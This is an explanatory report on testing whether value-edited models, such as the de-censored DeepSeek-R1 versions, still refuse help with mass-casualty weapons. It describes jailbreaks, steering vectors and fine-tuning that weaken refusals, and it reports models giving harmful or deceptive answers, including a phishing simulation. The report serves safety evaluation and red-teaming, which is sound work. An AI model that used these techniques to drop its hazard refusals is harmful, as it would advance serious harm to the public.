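# Verifying that a value-customized model still withholds catastrophic assistance

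## What a value edit changes and what must be checked afterwards

A value edit changes a language model, by further training or by altering its internal activations, to shift its political, moral or cultural outlook. The best-known examples remove state censorship from models published by Chinese companies. Perplexity's *R1 1776* and Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, for instance, are edited versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The edited model is called the value-customized model, and the model before the edit is called the original model.

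Value edits raise a safety question because the original model usually learned to refuse catastrophic assistance as well as to avoid certain political subjects. Catastrophic assistance is help that would materially advance mass-casualty harm, chiefly with biological, chemical, nuclear or large-scale cyber attacks, and a refusal to give it is a hazard refusal. An editor who wants the model to speak freely about history normally wants its hazard refusals to stay the same, and has to check whether they did.

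### How an edit reaches the model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large corpus, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer trains it further on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. Post-training stores the resulting habits of avoidance in the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing this stage as a safety filter on top of a neutral core.

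A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and alter. The download includes any restrictions in the weights, but not filters on the developer's servers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these restrictions accompany every later copy and every retrained version. Those copies and versions also inherit hazard refusals in the weights, along with any damage to those refusals.

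Fine-tuning is further training on a relatively small set of examples. To change a model's political outlook, an editor collects questions, pairs them with answers that express the desired outlook, and adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. Nothing in the procedure limits the adjustment to politics, so it can also change other behavior.

Activation steering changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers compare the average activations for two groups of prompts, such as those the model refuses and those it answers, and treat the difference as a direction. Pushing the activations along that direction while the model writes makes refusal more likely, and pushing them the other way makes it less likely. Fine-tuning can also shift activations along such directions. *Helpfulness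 Hurts* (2026) cites work that tracked traits such as sycophancy as directions and found that fine-tuning shifted them, most of all when the training data resembled the trait.

### Two kinds of refusal

A censored model may decline to say what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it will normally decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, perhaps in nearly the same words. The Tiananmen refusal withholds well-documented history, against a background of Chinese regulation that requires providers to restrict content threatening state power, national unity or social stability. Few developers would want to remove the nerve agent refusal, because it withholds help with killing people.

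Liu and colleagues separated political restriction from general caution by giving ten models requests that were identical except for the setting. The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the activity took place in China than in a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests about organising people more often than requests about criticising the government, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not explain this behaviour. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tests the same distinction by erasing the political content of a prompt from the model's internal representation, leaving the potentially harmful content in place, and checking how refusals change.

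A model can also withhold political information without refusing to answer. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, put 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese to several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of them. Two Qwen3.5 models, released ten months later, refused none, but an automated judge gave their answers the maximum score for party-line framing. Political refusals can also overlap with safety refusals. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tried to remove political refusals but considered a remaining refusal rate of 30 to 40% on their 340 test prompts a reasonable target, because some of those prompts verged on incitement to insurrection.

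Removing one kind of refusal can disturb the other partly because the model learns both in post-training, and what it learns there is fragile. In 2023 *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported that the safety training of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 degraded even when the new training data was benign, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later studies with the same result. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can weaken its refusal of harmful ones. An edit to remove censorship makes the same kind of change, from refusing to answering. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, suspect that most well-meaning developers do not know they are deploying a model with reduced safety.

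The other possibility is shared internal machinery, for which the evidence is mixed. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent different categories of harm fairly differently, while the direction that produces refusal is more similar across categories. If political refusals also depend on that common direction, an edit that suppresses it will weaken refusals on other topics too. Frank measured the angle between a political direction and a safety direction in five models. In four of them the two were close to perpendicular at every layer, which would let an editor change one without affecting the other. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, they nearly coincided in the early layers (a cosine of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction), but the cosine dropped to 0.16 when Frank defined the political direction with a broader set of questions.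 These estimates need a good deal of data. In another of the five models, the cosine was 0.83 with only eight pairs of safety prompts and 0.06 with 120 pairs.

The behavioural results are less reassuring. García-Ferrero and colleagues steered an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its refusals of political prompts fell from 92% to 24%, while its refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, stayed at 99%. When they applied the same method to two models of 4 billion parameters, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other. They believe that the small models compress all refusals into similar representations and that the large one keeps them apart. They may be right, but the large model refused only 81 to 92% of the harmful requests under seven other versions of the steering vector. These results may also conflict with Frank's less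 than they seem to, because Frank's directions contrast subject matter, sensitive against neutral and harmful against harmless. García-Ferrero and colleagues instead contrasted prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered, which is more likely to pick up refusal in general. Either way, somebody has to test the particular model, because an editor cannot infer that hazard refusals survived from the intention of the edit or from someone else's success with another model.

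### What the test has to show

"The model is still safe" is too loose to test. A usable version is this: for a defined set of hazardous requests, under defined conditions and numbers of attempts, the chance that the model gives useful help stays below a threshold and is no higher than in the original model. Write R(M) for the chance that model M produces at least one useful answer to a request from the set within the allowed attempts, and T for the threshold. The claim then has two parts:

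R(value-customized model) < T

R(value-customized model) ≤ R(original model)

Stating it this way requires the tester to choose the requests, conditions, attempts, judge and threshold, and each choice can change the verdict.

JailbreakBench includes prompts about fraud and disinformation, so its overall score doesn't show whether a model withholds catastrophic assistance. A model could refuse 99 of the 100 prompts and still be dangerous if the one it answered concerned a pathogen, or it could do badly overall and still refuse to help with weapons. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* acknowledges that its assessment checked for inappropriate content without considering how much harm the content could do, which is a serious gap when testing for catastrophic assistance.

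Test conditions include the language, the formatting around the request, any standing instructions to the model, and whether testers use jailbreaks, which are requests reworded or framed to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Small differences in these conditions can change the results. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3 the same harmful requests in two prompt formats, and it refused 96% in one and 59% in the other. Fraser and colleagues found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so even a careful before-and-after comparison can show differences that the change in values did not cause.

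The number of attempts matters because a model's output is usually partly random. If one attempt yields useful help with probability q, and the attempts are independent, then k attempts yield it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. A failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts is unlikely to appear in a single trial, but someone who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of seeing it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can detect and stop repeated attempts, but no one can monitor them when a user runs a private copy of an open-weight model.

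The judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether a response counts as refusal or as harmful help. Its decisions are used to calculate the two usual measurements. The refusal rate is the share of test requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests, disguised or not, that the judge counts as answered. The two often do not add up to 100%, since a reply can be evasive, garbled or beside the point. After fine-tuning, one web agent in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) had an attack success rate 38% higher and a refusal rate only 24% lower. Some judges are also crude. Zhao and colleagues followed a common convention and counted any response that contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot" as a refusal.

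Experiments can't determine the threshold for an acceptable failure rate. It depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much risk the people responsible will accept. They also have to decide whether the threshold applies to the average over all requests or to each request separately. A model that always refuses 99 requests and always answers one other has an average failure rate of 1%, even though it fails every time on that one request.

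### No worse than before, and safe

Relative safety means the value-customized model is no worse than the original, and absolute safety means its failure rate stays below a set threshold. A model can easily meet one standard without the other. If the original gives useful help on 40% of the requests and the customized model on 38%, the edit has made nothing worse, but the customized model is still unsafe by any reasonable threshold. If the original fails once in ten thousand requests, the customized model fails once in five hundred, and the threshold is 1%, the customized model passes even though the edit has made failure twenty times as likely.

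Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) observed the first situation in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small open models on harmless tasks and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions. One, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, began with a high rate of harmful answers. Fine-tuning lowered that rate, which would have looked like an improvement in safety to anyone who saw only the change.

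The relative part arguably matters most, because the original weights are already public and an edited copy that helps an attacker no more than they do adds little to the danger. This argument is weaker if the edited model reaches many more users. It also doesn't support a publisher's claim that the edited model is safe, which requires checking the absolute part.

### Willingness and capability

A model must be both willing and capable to give useful help. Willingness is its disposition to help with a request if it can, and capability is how good its help would be. Neither word implies anything about a mind. There are four possible cases: willing and capable, willing but not capable, capable but not willing, and neither.

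| | Capable | Not capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing** | Answers, and the answer advances the harm | Answers, but the answer is wrong or useless |
| **Not willing** | Refuses, though it could help if the refusal failed | Refuses, and would have little to offer anyway |

A refusal rate can at best distinguish the top row from the bottom row, not the left column from the right. Two models might each refuse 95% of a set of hazardous requests. If 2% of the weaker model's answers are useful, it gives useful help on one request in a thousand. If 40% of the stronger model's answers are useful, it gives useful help on one request in fifty, twenty times as often.

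An edit can also turn a model that refuses into one that answers but gets the facts wrong. When Frank removed the political direction from Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing, but 39% of its responses described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. An edit that did similar damage to a model's knowledge of chemistry would lower its attack success rate, at least with a competent judge, without making the model less willing to help. Automated judges, however, can count useless answers as harmful. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned some models on multiple-choice questions, those models began to answer safety questions with a single character, and Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, marked many of these replies as unsafe.

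People who assess value-customized models disagree about how much of this a test has to capture. Some think it is enough to compare refusals before and after the edit. Others want graders to score how much the answers would help an attacker. A third group wants refusals to hold across formats, languages and jailbreaks. A fourth would measure dangerous capability on a helpful-only model, a version whose refusals the testers have removed. Much of the disagreement is about whether automated judges can detect a change in hazardous help, whether a refusal that an editor has trained back into a model reflects its underlying willingness, and how many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure.

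## The view that comparing refusals before and after the edit is enough

The simplest check on a value edit is to give the original and value-customized models the same hazardous requests and compare how often each refuses. People who consider this sufficient argue that the models differ only in the edit, so if the requests, the judge and the settings that control randomness stay the same, any change in the refusal rate must come from the edit. They conclude that if the rate has not fallen, the edit has added no danger, and any remaining weakness was already available to everyone who downloaded the original.

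### The case for the comparison

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* used this design in 2023. The experimenters used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) in training and testing, so that they could attribute any loss of safety to the fine-tuning.

The comparison takes only a few hundred requests, two models and an automated judge, and nobody involved needs to know how to make a weapon. Outsiders can also repeat it, because published weights do not change and a sceptic can download both models years later and run the same requests. This is not possible with a hosted model that its developer has updated or withdrawn.

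The comparison also tolerates an imperfect judge better than a single measurement does. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of real refusals and mistakes a share f of answers for refusals. If a model really refuses a share p of the requests, the judge will report

s × p + f × (1 − p)

and the reported gap between two models with true refusal rates p₁ and p₂ will be

(s − f) × (p₁ − p₂).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true fall from 95% to 75% appears as a fall from 86% to 70%. Both reported rates are wrong, but they still show a large drop. The comparison works only if the judge makes the same errors on both models, and an edit that changes how a model phrases its answers may change those errors too.

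Testers can easily break the requirement to keep everything else the same. When Liu and colleagues tested Chinese models, a content-review system on the provider's platform blocked some requests, and the researchers counted those blocks as refusals, which was reasonable for their purpose. But a tester who queries the original model through such a platform and runs the edited copy on a private machine will mistake the loss of the platform's filter, which was never part of the weights, for an effect of the edit.

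### Two edits of DeepSeek-R1

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776 on February 19, 2025. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects, built a multilingual censorship detector from them, and used it to collect 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers. It then needed accurate, well-reasoned answers to train on, and has not disclosed exactly where it got them. eWeek reports that when asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, DeepSeek-R1 made no financial prediction and restated China's claim to the island, while R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included the risk of Chinese retaliation.

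Perplexity's model card reports two kinds of test. Human annotators and language-model judges used more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects to estimate how often the model evaded a question or sanitized its answer. Mathematics and reasoning benchmarks showed that it performed on a par with the original. The card reports no test of hazardous requests, or of harmful requests of any kind, for either model, and The Decoder's account of the release mentions none.

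Microsoft later reported that R1 1776 had regressed significantly on a set of grade-school mathematics problems in Chinese, a decline the benchmarks had not shown.

Microsoft's own edit, MAI-DS-R1, came with more evidence. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on about 350,000 examples concerning blocked topics, then tested the result on 3,300 prompts about such topics in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of them and R1 1776 answered 99.1%. MAI-DS-R1 reportedly answered 2.2 times as many prompts as DeepSeek-R1, which implies that the original answered about 45%. An internal language model also rated the answers' relevance from 0 to 4, and MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as R1 1776, probably because R1 1776 tended to give templated replies.

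To find out whether the training had made harmful output more likely, they gave all three models 320 queries from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 and its edited versions write out their reasoning before they answer, and a publicly available classifier scored the reasoning and the answer separately. This is a strength of the test because a model can work through hazardous details in its reasoning and then decline in its answer, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the reasoning too.

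Hassan and colleagues report that MAI-DS-R1 reduced harmful content by at least half in both parts, compared with DeepSeek-R1 and with R1 1776. They state the reduction as a ratio in the text and show the rates only in charts. The ratio supports a claim of relative safety but not of absolute safety, since a fall from 40% to 19% and a fall from 4% to 1.9% are both reductions of more than half. Microsoft does not claim absolute safety, and it warns in the model card that MAI-DS-R1 may still produce harmful content and recommends content filters and monitoring.

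### What the HarmBench queries cover

*HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, sorts its requests into seven subject categories. The researchers drew these categories partly from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, which prohibit many things other than mass murder.

| HarmBench category | Kinds of request | Possible catastrophic assistance |
|---|---|---|
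| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | Chemical and biological weapons; illegal drugs | The weapons requests |
| Cybercrime and unauthorized intrusion | Hacking and malware; CAPTCHAs | Only requests for large-scale attacks |
| Illegal activities | Fraud, theft, trafficking, extortion, violent crime, illegally acquiring weapons | Little or none |
| Misinformation and disinformation | Propaganda, election interference, defamation | None |
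| Harassment and bullying | Harassment, hate speech, encouraging self-harm | None |
| Copyright violations | Text of copyrighted books and lyrics | None |
| General harm | Graphic content, unsafe practices, privacy violations | None |

Weapons that could kill thousands share a category with illegal drugs, and nuclear weapons have no category. A total across all seven categories mostly measures things other than catastrophic assistance. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of the 320 queries ask for copyrighted text, 20 ask for help with chemical or biological weapons, and 220 concern everything else.

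| | Original model fulfils | Edited model fulfils |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (80) | 60 | 0 |
| Weapons (20) | 4 | 8 |
| Everything else (220) | 96 | 70 |
| **Total (320)** | **160 (50%)** | **78 (24%)** |

The overall attack success rate has more than halved, while help with weapons has doubled.

Nothing suggests that this happened with MAI-DS-R1. Hassan and colleagues report that it did better than both other models in nearly all categories, though they don't name the exceptions in the text. But their printed examples show what kind of improvement can lower the total. One prompt asks for the lyrics of "Piano Man". DeepSeek-R1 and R1 1776 supplied them, while MAI-DS-R1 withheld them on copyright grounds. The other two harmful requests concern car theft and a romance scam. Someone worried about pathogens would need a separate result for the weapons requests, ideally without the drug requests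 included.

Each HarmBench request has a functional type as well as a subject. Microsoft's 320 queries included the standard, contextual and copyright types. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) explains that contextual requests place the harmful aim in a realistic narrative or personal setting, which makes models considerably more likely to comply. The review also says that HarmBench's main purpose is to measure refusal under adversarial pressure. Microsoft describes generating responses to the queries but mentions no jailbreaks.

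Supporters of before-and-after comparison can fairly reply that these are faults in the choice of requests. A tester could replace the copyright queries with several hundred requests about pathogens, nerve agents and attacks on power grids, report each subject separately, and keep the rest of the design. That would test for catastrophic assistance much better and take little more work. But it would still count refusals without measuring how much the answers helped.

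### Safety training mixed into the edit

Microsoft's result has another limitation, which testing with different requests would not fix. Along with the examples on blocked topics, Hassan and colleagues trained the model on 110,000 examples of safety and non-compliance from Tulu 3, a public training collection. Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, but *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) cites studies in which mixing in explicitly safe examples restored it. The examples on blocked topics may therefore have made MAI-DS-R1 more willing to give harmful answers while the safety examples made it less so, and the HarmBench result shows only the combined effect.

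Write A for the attack success rate. Microsoft measured

A(political and safety examples) − A(original)

but the effect of the value edit alone is

A(political examples only) − A(original).

Suppose the original's rate is 30%, the political examples raise it to 40%, and the safety examples then lower it to 14%. The published comparison would show a fall of more than half, even though the value edit had made the model less safe. To separate the effects, a tester would have to train another version with only the political examples, and preferably one with only the safety examples. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so each extra version is expensive, and Microsoft was trying to release a good model rather than run an experiment.

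Someone deciding whether to use MAI-DS-R1 needs to know how the finished model behaves, not which examples produced its refusals, though refusals that come from late training may be shallower than they look. But someone planning a similar edit without the safety examples can learn almost nothing from Microsoft's numbers. R1 1776 would be a better guide, because neither Perplexity nor The Decoder describes any safety examples in R1 1776's training. It would need to be compared with DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft ran both models on the same 320 queries, but in its text it compares each only with MAI-DS-R1.

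### Steering away political refusals

Activation steering avoids the problem of mixed training because the tester can switch the edit on and off without changing the model's weights. García-Ferrero and colleagues used steering to remove political refusals, and in the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model this did not reduce refusals on JailbreakBench.

That result was the best of eight. The other seven versions of the steering vector mostly show a trade-off. With three of them, political refusals fell to between 27% and 34%, but the model refused only 81 to 84% of the harmful requests. With the other four, the model refused 87 to 92% of the harmful requests, but political refusals stayed at 47 to 67%. The best version avoided the trade-off completely, and it may be a better method. But García-Ferrero and colleagues chose it using the same 100 harmful prompts on which they report its success, and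 the best of several results on a small set tends to look better than it will on fresh prompts. Testing it on a second set of harmful requests, kept aside until they had chosen, would have settled whether it was better.

Their way of counting refusals is more careful than a search for stock phrases. Qwen often responds to political questions with a state-approved narrative or a change of subject, which a phrase search would count as an answer, so the researchers used a language model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, to mark each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. They combined the marks for five answers to each prompt, giving more weight to answers the tested model was more likely to produce. However, they describe generating the five answers with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next fragment of text. The five answers should therefore be nearly identical,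 and a harmful answer that the model gives only occasionally would probably not appear.

The 80-billion-parameter model also lost some ability when steered, which a refusal rate does not measure. Its score on a set of difficult engineering questions fell from 77% to 68% in the version with the best refusal results.

### A benchmark that rewards answering

Nous Research, a company that publishes open models with few restrictions, measured refusals for the opposite purpose. Its *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes RefusalBench, a set of 166 handwritten prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses, and each score is the average of five runs. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories where refusals raise the score: harm specific to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

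Hermes 4 scored 57.1 with its reasoning mode on, the highest of the models tested. Grok 4 scored 51.3, GPT-4o 17.67 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 4.79. These scores help someone find a model that seldom refuses, but they are weak evidence about whether it withholds catastrophic assistance. None of the three reversed categories concerns weapons. If any of the other 29 does, a model gains points by answering its prompts, so an edit that destroyed hazard refusals would look like an improvement. Even a breakdown by subject would be rough, because each category has only about five prompts.

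The RefusalBench results are a good reason to keep test settings the same. Hermes 4 scored 43.2 with its reasoning mode off, almost 14 points lower than with it on. A tester who ran the original model in one mode and the edited version in the other could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the edit.

### Training on values

Removing censorship is one kind of value edit. Researchers have also trained models to express particular human values and then checked for side effects.

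Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained a separate copy of Llama-2 7B on each of 154 value profiles. Each profile rates the importance of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as power, security, hedonism and benevolence. The researchers took 140 profiles from respondents to the European Social Survey and constructed 14 extreme ones, in which only a single value or group of values mattered. They trained each model first to write arguments that fit its profile, and then to predict how far it would agree with statements about values. For comparison, they trained other copies on general instructions, grammar correction and dialogue summaries.

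The value-trained models did worst on toxicity. When completing sentences likely to turn offensive, they averaged a toxicity probability of 31%, compared with 17% for the untrained model, 18% for the copy trained on summaries, and 5 to 6% for the copies trained on instructions or grammar. Offensive training data did not cause the increase. A toxicity classifier scored only five of the more than 8,000 training arguments above 50%, so screening the data for offensive text would not have alerted an editor to the problem.

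On direct requests for harmful help, by contrast, Choi and colleagues report slightly lower scores for value-trained models than for untrained ones in all three categories, on a scale where 5 is the most harmful. The scores were 4.10 against 4.31 for adult content, for example, and 3.43 against 3.51 for deception. The untrained model already gave harmful answers most of the time, so it had few refusals to lose. A before-and-after comparison can detect damage to refusals only if the original model refuses harmful requests.

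The effects also varied by value and by type of harm. Across the 154 models, a higher rating for power was associated with more hate speech and discrimination but less content about terrorism, physical violence and deception. A higher rating for hedonism was associated with more sexual content and physical harm. Averaging over all harms would partly cancel these effects, which is another reason to report results for catastrophic requests separately.

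Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tested refusals more directly. They trained eight open models from three families, each with 8 to 13 billion parameters, on 15 values one at a time. For each value, they used pairs of answers in which only one expressed the value, and trained the model to prefer that one. They then compared the trained models' refusals on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, with those of the original models. Training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy raised the refusal rate. Training for violence or deception lowered it, as expected, but training for creativity lowered it more.

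The creativity result is a useful warning to editors who assume that a benign value must be safe, but there are two reasons to interpret it cautiously. First, creativity may have done more damage partly because the training had more effect. The creativity set had 30,779 training pairs and the violence set only 637, and the models trained for violence hardly expressed it in ordinary writing. Second, some of the change in refusals may come from a standing instruction to express the value, which the value-trained models received during the test and the untrained versions did not. The 2023 experimenters had kept the system prompt the same to avoid this problem.

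Arora and colleagues also found that refusals changed while scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed almost the same. The benchmarks Perplexity published for R1 1776 measure the same sort of ability, so a model could score well on them and still have lost many of its refusals of hazardous requests.

Whether an edit seems to make a model safer can depend on which responses count as "before". *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on global citizenship values to make them less harmful when they answer as a given persona. Compared with the original responses in the voice of a harmful persona, fine-tuning lowered the harmfulness score by 0.15 for one Qwen model and 0.37 for another, while the responses stayed fairly faithful to the persona. But the models' default responses, which ignored the persona, were safer than the persona responses from either before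 or after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models therefore look like an improvement over the original persona responses but a deterioration from the default ones. For a value-customized model, the right baseline is the original model under its ordinary instructions, because that is what people would otherwise use.

### Sorting political from safety refusals

Successfully removing censorship lowers refusals of political requests, so a tester cannot treat every drop in refusals as damage. The tester needs separate sets of political and hazardous requests, and has to decide which requests belong in each.

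The usual method is to sort prompts by source. García-Ferrero and colleagues took their political prompts from a collection about Chinese politics and their harmful ones from JailbreakBench. This works for clear cases, such as a question about Tiananmen or a request for a nerve agent, but less well for prompts that are both political and dangerous.

Liu and colleagues paired 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful non-political ones of similar severity, and tested whether Chinese models refused the political ones especially often compared with American models. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests, but this is weak evidence. The study included only four models from each country. When the researchers reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" in all 70 possible ways, about a quarter of the assignments produced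 a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Leaving out two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, reduced the difference to −0.9 points.

Their experiment with otherwise identical requests set in different countries gave clearer results. Only the city names and the word for the government changed, and all the requests concerned lawful, nonviolent activity, so danger could not explain a refusal. Models treated the foreign and invented places alike, so naming a place did not by itself trigger refusals. A model that refuses the Chinese version but answers the other two is responding to the politics. A tester can apply the same method to hazardous requests. Whether a model refuses to help with a nerve agent should not depend on the country. If it does, the request belongs in the political set or needs rewriting.

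*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* describes a method that removes the wording of the request as well. The researchers assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half of them based on tweets that platforms had removed or withheld and half on prompts about China that they adapted to other countries. For each one they extracted the topics and asked the model whether it could answer questions about them. If a model refuses even this, it is avoiding the subject. With R₁ for the refusal rate on the full prompts and R₂ for the rate on the bare topics, they define

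S = 1 − R₂ / R₁

as the share of refusals that turn into compliance. A model that refuses 60% of the full prompts and 15% of the topics has S = 0.75. The other quarter of its refusals is the clearest evidence of censorship. The method is less informative about refusals that disappear, because reducing a prompt to its topic takes out any harmful request along with the political stance.

Some prompts will be hard to sort with any of these methods, and a tester has to read them individually. García-Ferrero and colleagues instead allowed for them with a single target, that the model should still refuse 30 to 40% of the political prompts. Their best version refused 24%, so by their own standard it may now answer some requests it should refuse. A tester can't tell whether it does from its 99% on JailbreakBench, because those requests are in the political set.

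## The view that answers should be graded by how much they would help

Even after separating political requests from hazardous ones, a tester who measures only the refusal rate counts every answer to a hazardous request as equally bad. Some answers would help nobody, since a model may agree enthusiastically but offer nothing specific, answer a different question, or invent its facts. Others would help despite sounding cautious, because the model opens with a warning or calls the material educational but still supplies the details. People who want answers graded argue that the danger depends on what an attacker could do with the text, so someone has to score the content.

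Supporters of this view have an extra argument when a model's values have been edited. An editor who removes censorship trains a model to answer questions fully instead of evading them. If that habit carries over to hazardous subjects, the model could refuse as many weapons requests as before but give more detailed answers to the rest, and a comparison of refusal rates would show no change.

### StrongREJECT

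*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known grading scheme. The team developed it partly because a published result did not hold up. Other researchers had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that only translated requests into a little-used language, and had printed the opening of an apparently dangerous answer. When Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment and read the full answers, they found no usable information.

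Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. A language model acts as judge and gives each response three scores. The first is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not. The other two rate how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, which the researchers then convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is

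(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A response that is not a refusal and is rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.75, the average of the rescaled ratings 1 and 0.5. Any refusal scores 0. The judge is instructed to ignore disclaimers in most cases, so a hedged but detailed answer keeps its score. The judge is also instructed to count a response as a refusal if it contains nothing specific that would help.

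Souly and colleagues tried ten qualities, including "harmful", "comprehensive" and "useful", and kept the two that best predicted their own ratings in a small trial. Neither is correctness, so a detailed, fluent but false answer can score well if the judge doesn't know the subject. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) reports that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, and proposes separate checks for factual accuracy and for whether the output would work.

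On average, StrongREJECT's scores were within about 0.01 of those given by five paid labellers, whereas a search for refusal phrases overestimated success by 0.48. The labellers could judge these responses because Souly and colleagues had chosen only requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This also made the responses safe to publish, but it means the 313 requests do not test for catastrophic assistance. Someone checking a value-customized model can use the scoring scheme but needs different requests.

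### Separating willingness from capability

Most jailbreaks scored far lower on StrongREJECT than in the papers that introduced them. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks that make a model more willing to answer also make it worse at answering. An ordinary model's score can't confirm this, because a model could score low by being either unwilling or unable to answer. They therefore ran two experiments designed to hold willingness constant, each with 37 jailbreaks.

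In the first experiment, the researchers used jailbreaks to disguise harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B that its developers had trained to undo its safety training. Dolphin answers such requests even without a jailbreak, so any change in its score should reflect the quality of its answers. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most often got past refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers. The second experiment is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o might refuse even a harmless question if the wording around it looks suspicious.

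Jailbreaks tend to lower the quality of a model's answers, but they do not always do so. When Souly and colleagues picked the most effective jailbreak for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three ordinary models they tested, so an attacker who keeps trying can avoid most of the loss.

A tester shouldn't expect the same loss in a value-customized model. If an edit has weakened hazard refusals, an attacker can ask in plain words, without a disguise that makes the answer worse. The second experiment's method is still useful, because harmless questions can show whether an edit has changed a model's ability. The steered 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, which did worse on engineering questions, might also give less useful answers to hazardous requests without being any more reluctant to answer.

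### Equal refusal rates, unequal help

Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester gives 200 hazardous requests to two edited models and each refuses 180 of them. Both have a refusal rate of 90%. Model A's 20 answers are vague, and each scores 0.2. Model B's are detailed and plausible, and each scores 0.8. With refusals counted as zero, the average usefulness scores are

Model A: 20 × 0.2 / 200 = 0.02

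Model B: 20 × 0.8 / 200 = 0.08.

Model B gives four times as much help by this measure.

An average can also mislead. A third model that gave 4 complete answers, each scoring 1, and 16 empty ones would average 0.02, the same as Model A. Four complete answers to hazardous requests are probably much worse than 20 vague ones, so a tester should also report how many answers scored above some high mark.

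DeepSeek-R1 responded safely more often than DeepSeek-V3, which does not write out long reasoning before it answers, but R1's unsafe answers were rated more helpful. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests based on government regulations and company policies. R1 responded safely to 51.6% of them and V3 to 38.8%. The researchers then took the requests that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models, which are trained to predict how highly people would rate a response. R1's answers scored higher for helpfulness. A smaller version of R1, made by training Llama 3.3 to reason in the same way, also gave more helpful unsafe answers than Llama 3.3 itself.

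A phishing test closely resembled the invented example. Zhou and colleagues instructed each model to trick a simulated victim across 200 conversations. R1 and V3 attempted the deception in every conversation, so their refusal rates were both zero. An automated judge rated their persuasion, rapport and argument from 0 to 5, and R1 averaged 2.89 while V3 averaged 2.17.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes a model's unsafe answers more harmful. Their evidence better supports the claim that these answers are more detailed and persuasive than the claim that they are more accurate. Reward models learn from ratings of ordinary responses, and R1's answers were more detailed and better organised, qualities people tend to like whether or not the facts are right.

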